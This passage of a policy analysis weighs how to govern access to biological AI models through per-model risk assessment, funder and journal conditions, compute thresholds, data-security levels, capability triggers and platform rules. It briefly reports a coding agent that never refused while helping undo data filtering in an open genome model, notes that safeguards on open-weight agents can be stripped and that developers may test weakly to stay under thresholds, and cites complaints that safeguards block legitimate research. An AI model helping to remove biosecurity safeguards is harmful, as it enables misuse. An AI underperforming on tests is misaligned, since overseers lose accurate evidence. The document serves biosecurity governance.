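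The general-purpose models that the Act does cover are also relevant, because they can operate biological tools for users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers of these models still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. The results are hard to compare, and the AI Office has limited information about how providers respond to worrying findings.

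GovAI also found that evaluations have mostly covered standard releases and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access. A model can pose a different risk in these programmes, particularly if those users get capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. GovAI recommends evaluating these programmes and deciding in advance what a provider will do when a model reaches a given capability threshold.

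The AI Office is also getting evidence that does not come from providers. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the Commission had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium. If ESM3 were brought under the Act, its developer would have to assess the risk and justify its precautions, but would still make the first decision about who could use the model.

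### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has relied mainly on research and guidance. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues recommended regular government risk assessments, research on technical safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers. They thought binding rules were premature because nobody understood the risks or the possible precautions well enough to decide what a law should cover.

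They also considered tests of individual biological tools impractical at the time, so they wanted assessments based on published research and expert opinion. Their organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, later made similar assessments with RAND Europe in the Global Risk Index. The UK's AI Security Institute has since published work on data filtering in biological models. The government therefore has better evidence than before, but developers can still ignore its advice.

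China regulates biotechnology research more directly. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, divides research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it, so the authorities can intervene before a project begins. However, the law was designed around work with living things, and it is unclear how far it covers projects done entirely on computers.

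China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research institutions that do not offer them, so they would not apply to a university that builds a protein model for its own use. Chinese and American researchers helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, but it is voluntary. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want officials, companies and scientists from China and the United States to hold regular talks on AI and biology, with an emphasis on practical measures such as DNA screening.

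### Funders

Funders can act before anyone has trained a model, when it is still cheap to change the plan. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in June 2024 with three founding signatories, commits its members to use that opportunity. The National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), a set of slides presented at a workshop in April 2025, lists its five commitments:

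- review biosecurity and biosafety before funding a project
- check afterwards whether researchers followed good practice
- write a plan for carrying out the pledge
- make a person or team responsible for these reviews
- share good practice with other funders

The compact covers bioscience in general and does not specify when a funder should require managed access. Joining is also voluntary. But a member that judges managed access necessary can make it a condition of a grant, which binds whoever accepts the money.

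At this stage the funder can only predict what the model will do. The model may turn out to be far more capable than the proposal suggested, or may not work at all. The funder could therefore require a second review before the researchers release the weights, which fits the compact's commitment to check on projects after funding them.

Funders are well placed to consider benefits because they already choose projects partly for their expected benefits. They can also pay for the restrictions they impose. The workshop slides include a call for government funders, such as the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, to support platforms that host biological AI models. A funder that required managed access without paying for it would leave a small laboratory with the costs that Rivera warned about. Funders cannot impose such requirements on a company that pays for its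 own research, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

### Journals

Leading journals generally expect authors to share the code and data that readers need to check a paper's main claims, and the same reasoning extends to an AI model's weights. A developer who restricts access to a risky model may therefore find it harder to publish than one who releases everything.

Editors sometimes make exceptions, as they did for AlphaFold 3 and Microsoft's DNA-screening data, but an academic planning a project can't count on getting one.

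The April 2025 workshop covered the benefits and risks of publishing computational work on biological agents. According to Pannu, it highlighted the need for an authoritative group to set up tiered oversight, in which high-risk research would get further assessment and researchers could share the rest openly. The National Academies slides recommend that publishers' policies include the options between fully open and fully closed. They also call for agreement with "non-traditional publishers". Preprint servers matter most here because they make papers public before peer review.

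Journals have the most complete evidence about what a model can do because they see the finished work, but they see it late. *Science* published the paper on AI-designed phages eleven months after King and colleagues first reported the work. If a developer posts a preprint and the weights together, a journal that finds a serious danger can reject the paper but can't undo the release of the weights.

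US policy adds little pressure on journals. The July 2026 policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research but doesn't require it. The government may end up encouraging more openness with data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's bill summary, *AI Ready Bio Data Standards Act* (2026), says that NIST's advisers would work with journals on adopting the new data standards.

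A journal could protect peer review without demanding public weights. It could require authors to give reviewers confidential access, deposit a fixed version of the model with a trusted host and let qualified researchers apply to use it. The journal would still require open release of low-risk models.

### Binding or voluntary rules

Voluntary commitments have not made risk assessment common. In 2024 a group of biological AI developers signed a statement of values that included safety evaluations. Yet documented risk assessments were rare in Epoch AI's survey, which covers models released since September of that year. Many developers of the surveyed models had probably never signed the statement. Any voluntary scheme has this weakness, because it works best on people who already agree with it.

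A binding rule would also stop careful developers from losing users and academic credit to less careful ones. Pannu argues that clear standards can encourage useful research, since scientists would know what was allowed. Some AI companies want binding rules, at least for other companies' products. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter in June asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

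A binding rule needs a definition, and a poor one can be worse than none. The EU's language criterion covers chatbots but probably not ESM3, whose developer might reasonably conclude that it has no obligations under the law. Voluntary guidance is easier to correct. It also spares small laboratories legal costs while the evidence is weak, which is much of the reason Smith and colleagues wanted to start with it. And a national law can't stop researchers elsewhere from publishing a similar model.

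A law could require an assessment without dictating the result. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that developers of the most advanced biological design tools document the dual-use risks before they release the weights. Such a requirement would address the lack of any public record for most models, without first requiring agreement on how much risk is acceptable. It should also require developers to estimate what each research community would lose under tighter access, which almost no current rule does.

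Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want binding national standards, which would go further, but the case for them is weaker for now. Two competent assessors can still assign the same model different risk levels, and if a law attached penalties to those levels, courts would have to settle scientific disagreements that experts have not resolved.

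## Can every model be assessed on its own?

NTI's framework and the Global Risk Index both assess one model at a time. A per-model standard would make this a common procedure that developers everywhere use to set each model's access level. But there are more than a thousand biological AI models, many of them change after release, and people increasingly use several together. Some of these difficulties would only make the standard more work to apply, while others would stop it from working for certain models.

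### The amount of work

If one person needed two weeks to assess a model (an invented figure), they could assess 23 models in a 46-week working year.

| What the assessors cover | Models | Assessor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool the Global Risk Index found | 1,131 | 49 |
| The tools it shortlisted for possible frontier capabilities | 367 | 16 |
| The tools it assessed | 57 | 2.5 |

These figures cover only the existing tools. Epoch AI found 1,196 models released in about a year and a half, or roughly 800 a year. Keeping up would take about 35 full-time assessors, or 70 if each model had two independent reviewers.

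A government could afford this. If an assessor costs $200,000 a year (also an invented figure), 49 assessor-years would cost just under $10 million. Giving each of the 1,131 tools a study like the $1.1 million gain-of-function analysis would cost more than $1.2 billion. Finding the assessors may be harder, because few people understand both biological AI and how weapons programmes work.

The developers could also do most of the assessment themselves. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures, in four months. That is about a year of one person's time, so a two-week assessment would have added about 4% to the work. But small groups often lack biosecurity expertise and have reasons to prefer a low score, so someone else would still have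 to check any answers that looked worrying.

### What triage saves and what it misses

Triage means sorting models quickly so that full assessments go to those that need them most. If a first look took half a day, one person could screen all 1,131 tools in about two and a half years. Fully assessing 57 tools would bring the total to about five assessor-years, a tenth of the work of fully assessing all 1,131.

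No single test suits every kind of tool, so the first assessment has to rely on published papers and expert opinion. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, point out that a test of whether a protein designer could produce toxins is no use for assessing a program that assembles genomes. They suggest starting with a broad literature review and having experts probe only the kinds of tools that look risky. Evaluators could then turn the experts' findings into automated tests for later models. This order also limits the number of hazardous tests created, which matters because a test can itself show people how to carry out a dangerous task.

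Choosing which biological tools to examine closely is harder than choosing which chatbots to examine, because an evaluator of chatbots can begin with a few leading companies. Smith and colleagues add that nobody knows which step towards a biological weapon is the hardest. Without knowing that, an assessor can't be sure which kind of tool would help an attacker most.

Triage can miss important tools. The index left 310 of its 367 tools unscored, and its shortlist favoured those that might be at the frontier. An older tool that is easy to use could matter more to a beginner. A screen that relies on papers will also miss any capability that the developers didn't notice or chose not to describe.

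Assessors could check the screen by fully assessing a random sample of the 764 tools that did not make the shortlist. Assessing 50 would take one person a little over two years. If they found no dangerous tools, that would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 6% of the 764 are dangerous, because at a rate of 6% a sample of 50 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. But 6% of 764 is still 46 tools. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would have to assess about 250 tools, which would take one person eleven years.

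The amount of work therefore doesn't defeat a per-model standard. Triage makes it affordable, at the price of missing some dangerous models.

### Versions that nobody assessed

An assessment describes a model as it was when someone tested it. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and about one in five models in Epoch AI's survey were fine-tuned versions of another.

Most of these versions would not need a full assessment. A version of WashStable trained further on detergent enzymes could keep the original score, while a general protein model trained further on measurements from a human virus would need a new one. Full assessments of all 253 fine-tuned models in the survey would take eleven assessor-years. If checking what had changed took two days per model, the total would be just over two assessor-years.

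Assessing each model on its own works only for versions that assessors know about. A host can track its users' fine-tuning, but nobody can track private versions of an open model. Developers of open models therefore have to assess both what the model does at release and what someone could turn it into. Assessors can test the second by fine-tuning the model before release, but only with the methods and data that exist at the time.

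Fine-tuning is also getting easier. In March 2026 an AI engineer with years of relevant experience but no background in biology used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to try to undo the data filtering in an open genome model. Righetti and colleagues report that the work took a weekend and that the agent never refused. The attempt only partly succeeded, because the improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant. But Righetti and colleagues conclude that safeguards that depend on coding being difficult may not last long.

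Fine-tuning therefore only makes the standard more burdensome to apply to hosted models, but it rules out useful reassessment of open models. The one assessment before an open model's release has to allow for everything people might later do with the weights.

### Models that work together

A researcher might use one model to propose proteins, a second to predict their shapes and a third to rank them. The combination could be worrying even if each model is harmless alone. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss such risks because the risks arise where the categories meet.

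Assessing every combination of tools is impossible. The 57 tools assessed in the index form 1,596 pairs, which would take 69 assessor-years at two weeks per pair. All 1,131 tools form 639,015 pairs, which would take nearly 28,000 assessor-years, and groups of three would take far longer.

AI agents make this more urgent because they can run the tools for people who lack the skill to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, argued in July 2026 that agents and biological tools together may create capabilities that evaluators would not see by testing either alone. An agent can choose a tool, prepare the input, fix errors and explain the output. It might also use published papers and open software to recreate part of what a restricted tool does.

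When Lee and colleagues tested seven agents, many scored about 80% at naming a suitable tool for a stated function. All of them did worse when they had to work out from a realistic scenario which tool was needed. They could also operate two biological tools, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. The tests covered only the first steps of a project and did not check whether the resulting designs would work. They also date from June 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved since.

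Companies can block some of this by having their agents refuse requests. The closed models in the study often refused questions that carried some risk, especially about viruses. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports, based on interviews, that safeguards often restrict legitimate researchers' harmless use of biological tools. Someone determined to misuse these tools could also switch to an open-weight agent and remove its safeguards.

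A partial solution is to score each tool as if its user had a capable agent. The assessor would then treat the tool's difficulty of use as little protection, and would not need to repeat the assessment for every new agent. Some tools would move up a risk level, including some that are hard to use today. Evaluators could also test a few typical sequences of tools with the leading agents. The Forum similarly recommends that companies look for warning signs across all the steps an agent takes, because the individual requests may not look suspicious.

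Assessing each model in isolation misses the risks that arise when models are combined with other tools. Assuming a skilled user accounts for the help that AI agents give beginners, but it doesn't show what several tools can achieve together. No practical procedure would find every dangerous combination, so other protections, such as DNA screening, have to address some of the remaining risk.

### Assessors who disagree

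A common standard will give similar models similar access levels only if different assessors reach similar conclusions. The best evidence on whether they do comes from laboratory biology. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each. The reviewers read a short description of each project and answered questions based on US government guidance. They then rated the project's dual-use risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight precautions they would recommend.

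For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of the precautions. They mostly agreed that the students did not need to change or stop the project, but they agreed on the other six precautions only 53% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match. The experts' ratings varied as much as those of 49 synthetic biology students who did the same exercise.

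The experts also disagreed about the field as a whole. When Greene and colleagues asked them how much of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

Putting reviewers in groups helps, but a group can still miss a serious objection. Two of the eight experts who considered one project's precautions thought the students should stop. If a quarter of all experts held that view, a random panel of five would have a 24% chance of including none of them (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24).

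These results probably exaggerate how much assessors of AI models would disagree. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the students. Experts would probably agree about WashStable, but the models that most need a careful decision are also borderline, and assessors have less experience with them than with laboratory work.

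More assessors would reduce random errors. If each has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a model belongs above or below a certain risk level, a majority of three would be right about 78% of the time, and a majority of five about 84%. These figures assume that the assessors err independently. If they all relied on the same misleading paper, adding more of them would not correct the resulting error.

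Greene and colleagues also suggest improvements that take less effort. Reviewers could write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, explain exactly how they think harm would occur, and receive background information on likely attackers. Where experts already agree, a simple rule could replace the discussion. Another source of disagreement is how much risk to accept. Experts told Teran that the field had concentrated on evaluations without first deciding what level of risk would be too high.

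A standard can still work when assessors disagree, though disagreement makes it more expensive to run and less fair to developers of borderline models. Developers must not be allowed to choose their assessors, because they would learn who was most lenient.

### Keeping scores current

A score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. New AI agents may make the model easier to use, a laboratory may show that its designs work, or a better model may make it irrelevant. In December 2025 the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein designer about ten times as fast as its predecessor. It combines abilities that used to require several specialised models, so an assessment of the earlier version would be of little use in judging it.

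Teran also describes how, in two to five years, a model, an automated laboratory and further training could form a continuous loop. The model would propose designs, learn from the experiments and propose better ones. Such a model would have no fixed version to assess. Its developers might have to limit what the loop could work on, and pause it for a new assessment when the model's abilities changed by a stated amount.

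Reassessing 57 models every year would take two and a half assessors. The developer could also give each score an expiry date and list events that would require an earlier review.

RAND is trying to make assessment continuous. It described earlier studies of biological AI tools, including its own index, as "mostly static and descriptive". The index's planned successor, the Risk Index Observatory, will eventually search the web automatically for new tools, according to RAND. A language model built for the task will help decide from their technical descriptions which ones experts should review. RAND says the Observatory will also give officials early warnings of new high-risk capabilities.

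The Observatory also plans a calculator for developers. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and release plan, and would receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. The developer could therefore compare several access levels before choosing one. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate, which is sensible because a developer could change the inputs until the estimate looked acceptable.

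Most of this is still a plan. Zakaria presented the main parts in January 2026, and RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* lists the project with a date of 1 June. Later in the year, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* described it as still in development and reliant on literature reviews. Automation could make the initial assessment of each tool much cheaper, but assessments that rely on technical descriptions will be no better than those descriptions. The system may find a new protein design model within days of its release and still fail to establish what the model can do.

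Biological AI models are already counted almost continuously. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes a public dataset that is available as a file updated daily, and data on safeguards is available on request. An observatory could start from such a list and spend its money on assessing the models.

Outdated scores are mainly a problem for models whose developers can still tighten access, because nothing the Observatory finds can change the decision to release an open model.

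### Seventy-six countries

The tools in the index came from 76 countries, and the 57 its team assessed came from 24. Developers in 24 countries could use the same form, but they answer to different laws, funders and universities. Someone would have to translate the guidance, train assessors in each region and settle disputes between assessors. GovAI thinks self-regulation is less likely to work for biological tools than for chatbots because there are so many developers in so many places.

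This makes assessing models harder but not impossible. The bigger difficulty is that a developer in one country can undo a restriction that a developer in another has accepted.

### When a similar model is already open

Restricting a model achieves little if people can download another that does the same job. Boltz-1, for example, matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 and was open to everyone. Righetti and colleagues reasoned similarly when they decided to publish their fine-tuning experiment. They judged that it added little danger because other public models already performed better on the relevant tasks.

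This reasoning is often correct for a single developer, but if every developer follows it, nobody restricts anything. In an invented example, ten developers have each built an equally capable model. Opening one model's weights would bring its users $3 million a year more than hosted access would. Once any of the ten is open, attackers have the capability, and the expected harm is $100 million a year, no matter how many more are opened.

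| What the other nine do | If the tenth developer restricts its model | If it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All restrict theirs | No extra benefit and no added harm | $3 million in benefit, $100 million in harm |
| At least one releases | Its users lose $3 million, and the harm is the same | Its users gain $3 million, and the harm is the same |

If all ten release their weights, users gain $30 million and the expected harm is $100 million, so the net result is $70 million worse than if all ten had restricted access. Yet once one model is open, restricting any single one of the others doesn't improve the outcome, and the net-value formula would favor releasing each of them.

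The table also shows why a common standard could help. A developer that cares about harm to other people would choose to restrict its model as long as it expected the other nine to do the same, and the standard gives it a reason to expect that. A developer that counts only the benefit to its users would release in every case, and only a binding condition from a funder, publisher or government would stop it.

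Adoption has to be very wide because one open model is enough to defeat the standard. If each of ten developers had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 60%. With fifty developers, it would be about 8%. If one of the ten released its model openly, the other nine's restrictions would cost their users $27 million a year with no safety benefit, and those developers would probably drop them. Hardly any developers of biology-specific models have safeguards now, so the standard would start close to the worst case.

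Real substitutes are rarely perfect, which makes restriction more useful than the example suggests. A copy takes time to build and may be less accurate or harder to use. In the example, if all ten developers held back for one year before someone released a copy, they would avoid $100 million in expected harm at a cost of $30 million. That year could also give DNA companies time to improve their screening.

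How quickly others can copy a model depends largely on its training data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The archive of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion to produce, but it is public. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs attributes large gains in its newest drug design system partly to private data, and that the company gives outsiders no access. Competitors can't easily copy a system like that, so restricting access to it achieves more than restricting access to a model trained on public data.

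Coding agents, by contrast, reduce the skill needed to build a model, so a growing number of people could produce a substitute. Even if developers of the most capable tools in 24 countries agreed on a standard, a small group outside the agreement could build something comparable.

A standard also needs a rule for how to count existing open models. Suppose each new model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best open one. Every developer could truthfully say that its release adds little, but after twenty releases the best open model would be about 2.7 times as useful to an attacker as the best one before them. To prevent this, the standard could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were open on the day it took effect. Developers could release any model that gave attackers no more help than the baseline. The first model to give clearly more help would be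 restricted, so the next developer could not cite it as an open equivalent.

This wouldn't take back anything already public, and it would spare researchers restrictions that protect nobody. But if one developer released a more dangerous model anyway, restricting others like it would again achieve little. The standard could then either exempt those models, which would reward the breach, or keep restricting them, which would burden their users. Because people can use the released model instead, the standard can fail completely for a given capability, however accurate the assessments are. To prevent that, the standard has to cover nearly everyone able to build such a model before any of them releases one.

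## Would rules based on data, computing power or capability work better?

Full assessments are slow and assessors often disagree, so governments and researchers have looked for proxy rules. These replace a full assessment with an easier check of a model's computing power, its training data or a particular capability. A hosting platform can also apply one set of rules to every model it carries.

Each kind of rule can be judged by what it costs to apply to one more model, how many dangerous models it misses, how many harmless ones it catches, how easily people can get round it, and whether it accounts for the benefits to research.

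### Computing power

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report to the US government. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations during training for models in general and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump later rescinded the order.

The order required reports on matters such as cybersecurity and safety testing, but it did not limit who could use a model. A developer could have filed these reports and then posted the weights for anyone to download.

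A computing-power threshold is attractive because it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an official can check the estimate without knowing any biology. For general-purpose models, the number also gives some indication of capability, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

The biological threshold would have covered very few models at first. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models and identified only one above the threshold, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B. A Chinese university and a Chinese company developed it, so a US reporting rule might not have applied to them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

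Later comparisons show a more serious problem, which is that the threshold sorts models in the wrong order.

| Model | What it does | Operations used in training | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Represents and generates proteins | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures | 1.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| ESM3, open version | Generates proteins | About 6.5 × 10²¹ | No |
| RoseTTAFold | Predicts structures | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No |
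| RFdiffusion | Designs proteins | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | No |

Rivera uses AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion to argue that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. Designing a new protein probably has more potential for harm than predicting the shape of an existing one, yet RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, used less than a four-hundredth of the computing power that would have triggered a report. AlphaFold 3 might have been exempt because it learned from structures as well as sequences. The same problem arises within the ESM3 family, where the largest, hosted version was above the threshold and the version anyone can download was below it.

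A threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion would also cover many harmless models. RoseTTAFold used more computing power than RFdiffusion, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000 to train. Even a very low threshold would miss some capable tools. Rivera gives the example of GEMME, which has only a handful of parameters but ranked tenth of 72 models at predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some large protein language models.

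The word "primarily" in the order left another gap. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens. All seven billion or so known protein sequences would make up about a fifth of that data if they averaged 300 amino acids each, with one token per amino acid. A model trained on this mix would capture as much protein biology as a specialised one, but it would not count as primarily biological and would fall below the threshold for general models.

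Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm the officials handling them. The computing power used to train biological models has grown less predictably. Epoch AI found in 2024 that it had grown eight- to tenfold a year, but Villalobos and Atanasov later found that the rapid growth had ended in 2021. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and methods can make a model more capable without more computing power.

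That report recommends using computing power only to select models for closer examination, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Both are mainly about general-purpose AI. The case for relying on computing power is even weaker in biology, where Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint on progress than computing power. Epoch AI suspects this is even more true of capabilities relevant to misuse.

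### Training data

If data are the main constraint, it makes sense to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Doni Bloomfield, Allison Berke and colleagues, proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels of laboratories.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
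|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
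| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | The same, plus a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand | A secure research environment with the closest monitoring |

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. This is plausible, since about 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from cellular organisms and only 2% from viruses, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. But the burden would be very uneven. An enzyme engineer might never encounter the system, while a virologist would find that even plain genome sequences from a plant virus were at level 1.

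The rules would cover only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. So they would not affect a model trained on existing databases, however capable it was.

For the most sensitive data, the data's level would also largely determine access to any model trained on it. Bloomfield and colleagues want the secure research environments at levels 3 and 4 to block the export of weights trained on highly hazardous data. The developer could still offer hosted access but could not release the weights openly.

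Controlling data could also make it safer to open up other models, because fine-tuning can undo data filtering only if someone can get the data that was filtered out.

Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme depends on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. Predicting how easily a virus spreads, for example, would require measurements related to spread. Experiments that left viruses out of the training data give this some support, but Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that several models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If large models can predict dangerous traits from sequences that are already public, restricting access to new measurements will achieve much less, and they accept that they would then have to revise the levels. They call for systematic experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what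 changes.

The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. For example, new measurements for training the model that designs gene-therapy viruses able to evade existing immunity might belong at level 3, because the virus infects people and the measurements concern immune evasion. But the purpose is medical, and the virus is useful in gene therapy because it is comparatively safe. Level 3 controls could prevent a hospital from running the finished model on its own computers.

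To make the definitions more objective, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would specify the virus families, types of data and amounts of data that belong at each level. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and appeals are meant to address problems seen with human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on access and scientists have little way to challenge the decisions. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists.

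Classifying a dataset could be cheap once clear rules exist, but secure research environments with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build them and user fees to help cover the running costs. Rivera is concerned about fairness, because well-funded groups could produce their own data or get privileged access while others went without.

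The proposal accounts for research benefit most clearly in its exemption for outbreaks. Policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists could share results immediately. This would help vaccine researchers when speed matters most. But data made public during an outbreak stay public afterwards, so the exemption would permanently release information about some pathogens already known to spread.

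### Capability triggers

A rule can also depend on what a model can do. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by Berke and colleagues at RAND, uses an "if-then" structure, in which a tool reaching the threshold for a hazardous capability triggers a policy response. The framework also includes preparations policymakers can make before any tool reaches the threshold. Berke and colleagues argue that nothing now ties safeguards to particular advances in biological AI, and that existing governance can't respond in near real time.

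Agreeing on the response before a model is built has a practical advantage, because a laboratory that has already spent two years on a model has a strong interest in arguing that it is harmless.

The National Academies' 2025 report recommended a similar strategy for the US government, and *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces its examples. In one example, if good datasets become available that link viral genomes to records of how the viruses spread, officials should check whether anyone is developing new models of transmissibility. If models appear that can infer from a pathogen's genome how it spreads, officials should watch for attempts to make existing pathogens spread more easily.

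The Academies' responses are mostly to watch and assess. To turn this example into an access rule, a regulator would need to add a test and a consequence. Under a hypothetical rule, a developer whose model predicts the spread of new variants much better than any public model does would keep the weights private until outside experts had reviewed the model. Preparations would include developing the test, recruiting the experts and finding an organisation to host the model.

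The approach is popular with specialists. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative brought about 25 experts together at a workshop in Paris in 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support there for frameworks that tie concrete triggers to responses decided in advance. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) also calls for clear triggers for action in addition to voluntary safeguards. However, there is no record yet of such a rule working for a biological model.

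Experience with chatbots suggests that thresholds are hard to put into words. Anthropic has one threshold for models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that help with novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its Opus 4.7 model and many others would already have passed the higher threshold if it were read literally. The company treats the wording as a poor proxy for the risk it had in mind. If a company with its own biosecurity staff has trouble wording a threshold for its own models, a regulator writing one for hundreds of different biological tools will find it harder.

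Decisions also have to be made before a model clearly crosses a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic concluded a later model met the lower threshold but not the higher one, yet introduced protections related to both. The essay proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on how far a model eases particular bottlenecks. For a biological model, an early warning might lead to a full assessment and a later one to restricted access to its weights.

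A rule based on capability needs a test of capability, and few exist for biological tools. Rivera notes that developers often measure how well a model's ranking of designs matches experimental results. This measure is useful to scientists but hard to translate into risk. Rivera would prefer tests that show how much a tool helps a non-expert, similar to studies in which people attempt a task with or without a chatbot.

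A capability trigger only partly replaces assessing each model. It sets the response in advance, but someone still has to test what the model can do. Testing each model will stay expensive until evaluators have automated tests, and a developer who doesn't want its model to cross a threshold can test half-heartedly.

### Rules for a whole platform

A platform could set one rule for everything it hosts, so a regulator or funder would deal with a few platforms instead of hundreds of laboratories. Moulange and colleagues list shared infrastructure for distributing models as one of their most promising measures.

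Such a rule can be most effective on a platform that runs the models itself, because a site that only distributes weights cannot control how they are used after download.

Rivera describes a possible template from medical research. The All of Us programme, which gives scientists access to Americans' genetic and health data, has a public tier and two restricted tiers, called registered and controlled. To use the restricted tiers, researchers must belong to an institution that takes responsibility for them, complete training, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct. They describe each new project but go through approval only once. Rivera calls this a "passport" and recommends it for a US government scheme that would give researchers sensitive data and the computers to use it.

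A passport avoids many repeated checks. If 2,000 researchers each used five restricted models (invented figures), five separate hosts would carry out 10,000 checks in total, while a shared platform would carry out 2,000. The platform could also afford trained staff to consider unusual applicants, which a small laboratory could not.

A shared platform also records every step when a user or an AI agent combines several of its tools, so its operator is more likely than separate hosts to notice a dangerous combination of requests that each look harmless.

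A uniform rule treats low-risk and high-risk models alike. A strict rule would make people prove their identity to use WashStable, the imaginary model for detergent enzymes. A rule loose enough for WashStable would do little to protect a model trained on pathogen data. Platforms can use tiers, as All of Us does, but someone would still have to assess each model to decide which tier it belongs in.

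Developers who dislike a platform's rules can also avoid them by putting the weights on another platform or a personal website. Platform rules would cover many more models if funders required grant holders to use an approved platform, or if developers got free computing power for using one.

### How the rules compare

Nobody has measured how often any of these rules would misclassify biological models, so the comparison below rests on judgement.

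| Rule | Cost per model | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches | Ways round it | Is research benefit considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-power threshold | Very low | Many small, specialised ones | Large general ones | Train more efficiently or mix in other data | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Low to classify, high for secure computing | Those trained on existing or unrestricted data | Some medical models that use virus data | Produce the data or get them from abroad | Partly, mainly through the outbreak exemption |
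| Capability trigger | High until good tests exist | Those whose abilities the tests fail to reveal | Few, if the threshold is well worded | Test weakly, or fine-tune after release | Only if the planned response allows for it |
| Platform-wide rule | Very low once the platform exists | Any that are hosted elsewhere | Potentially all of them | Use another platform | No, though a light rule limits the loss |

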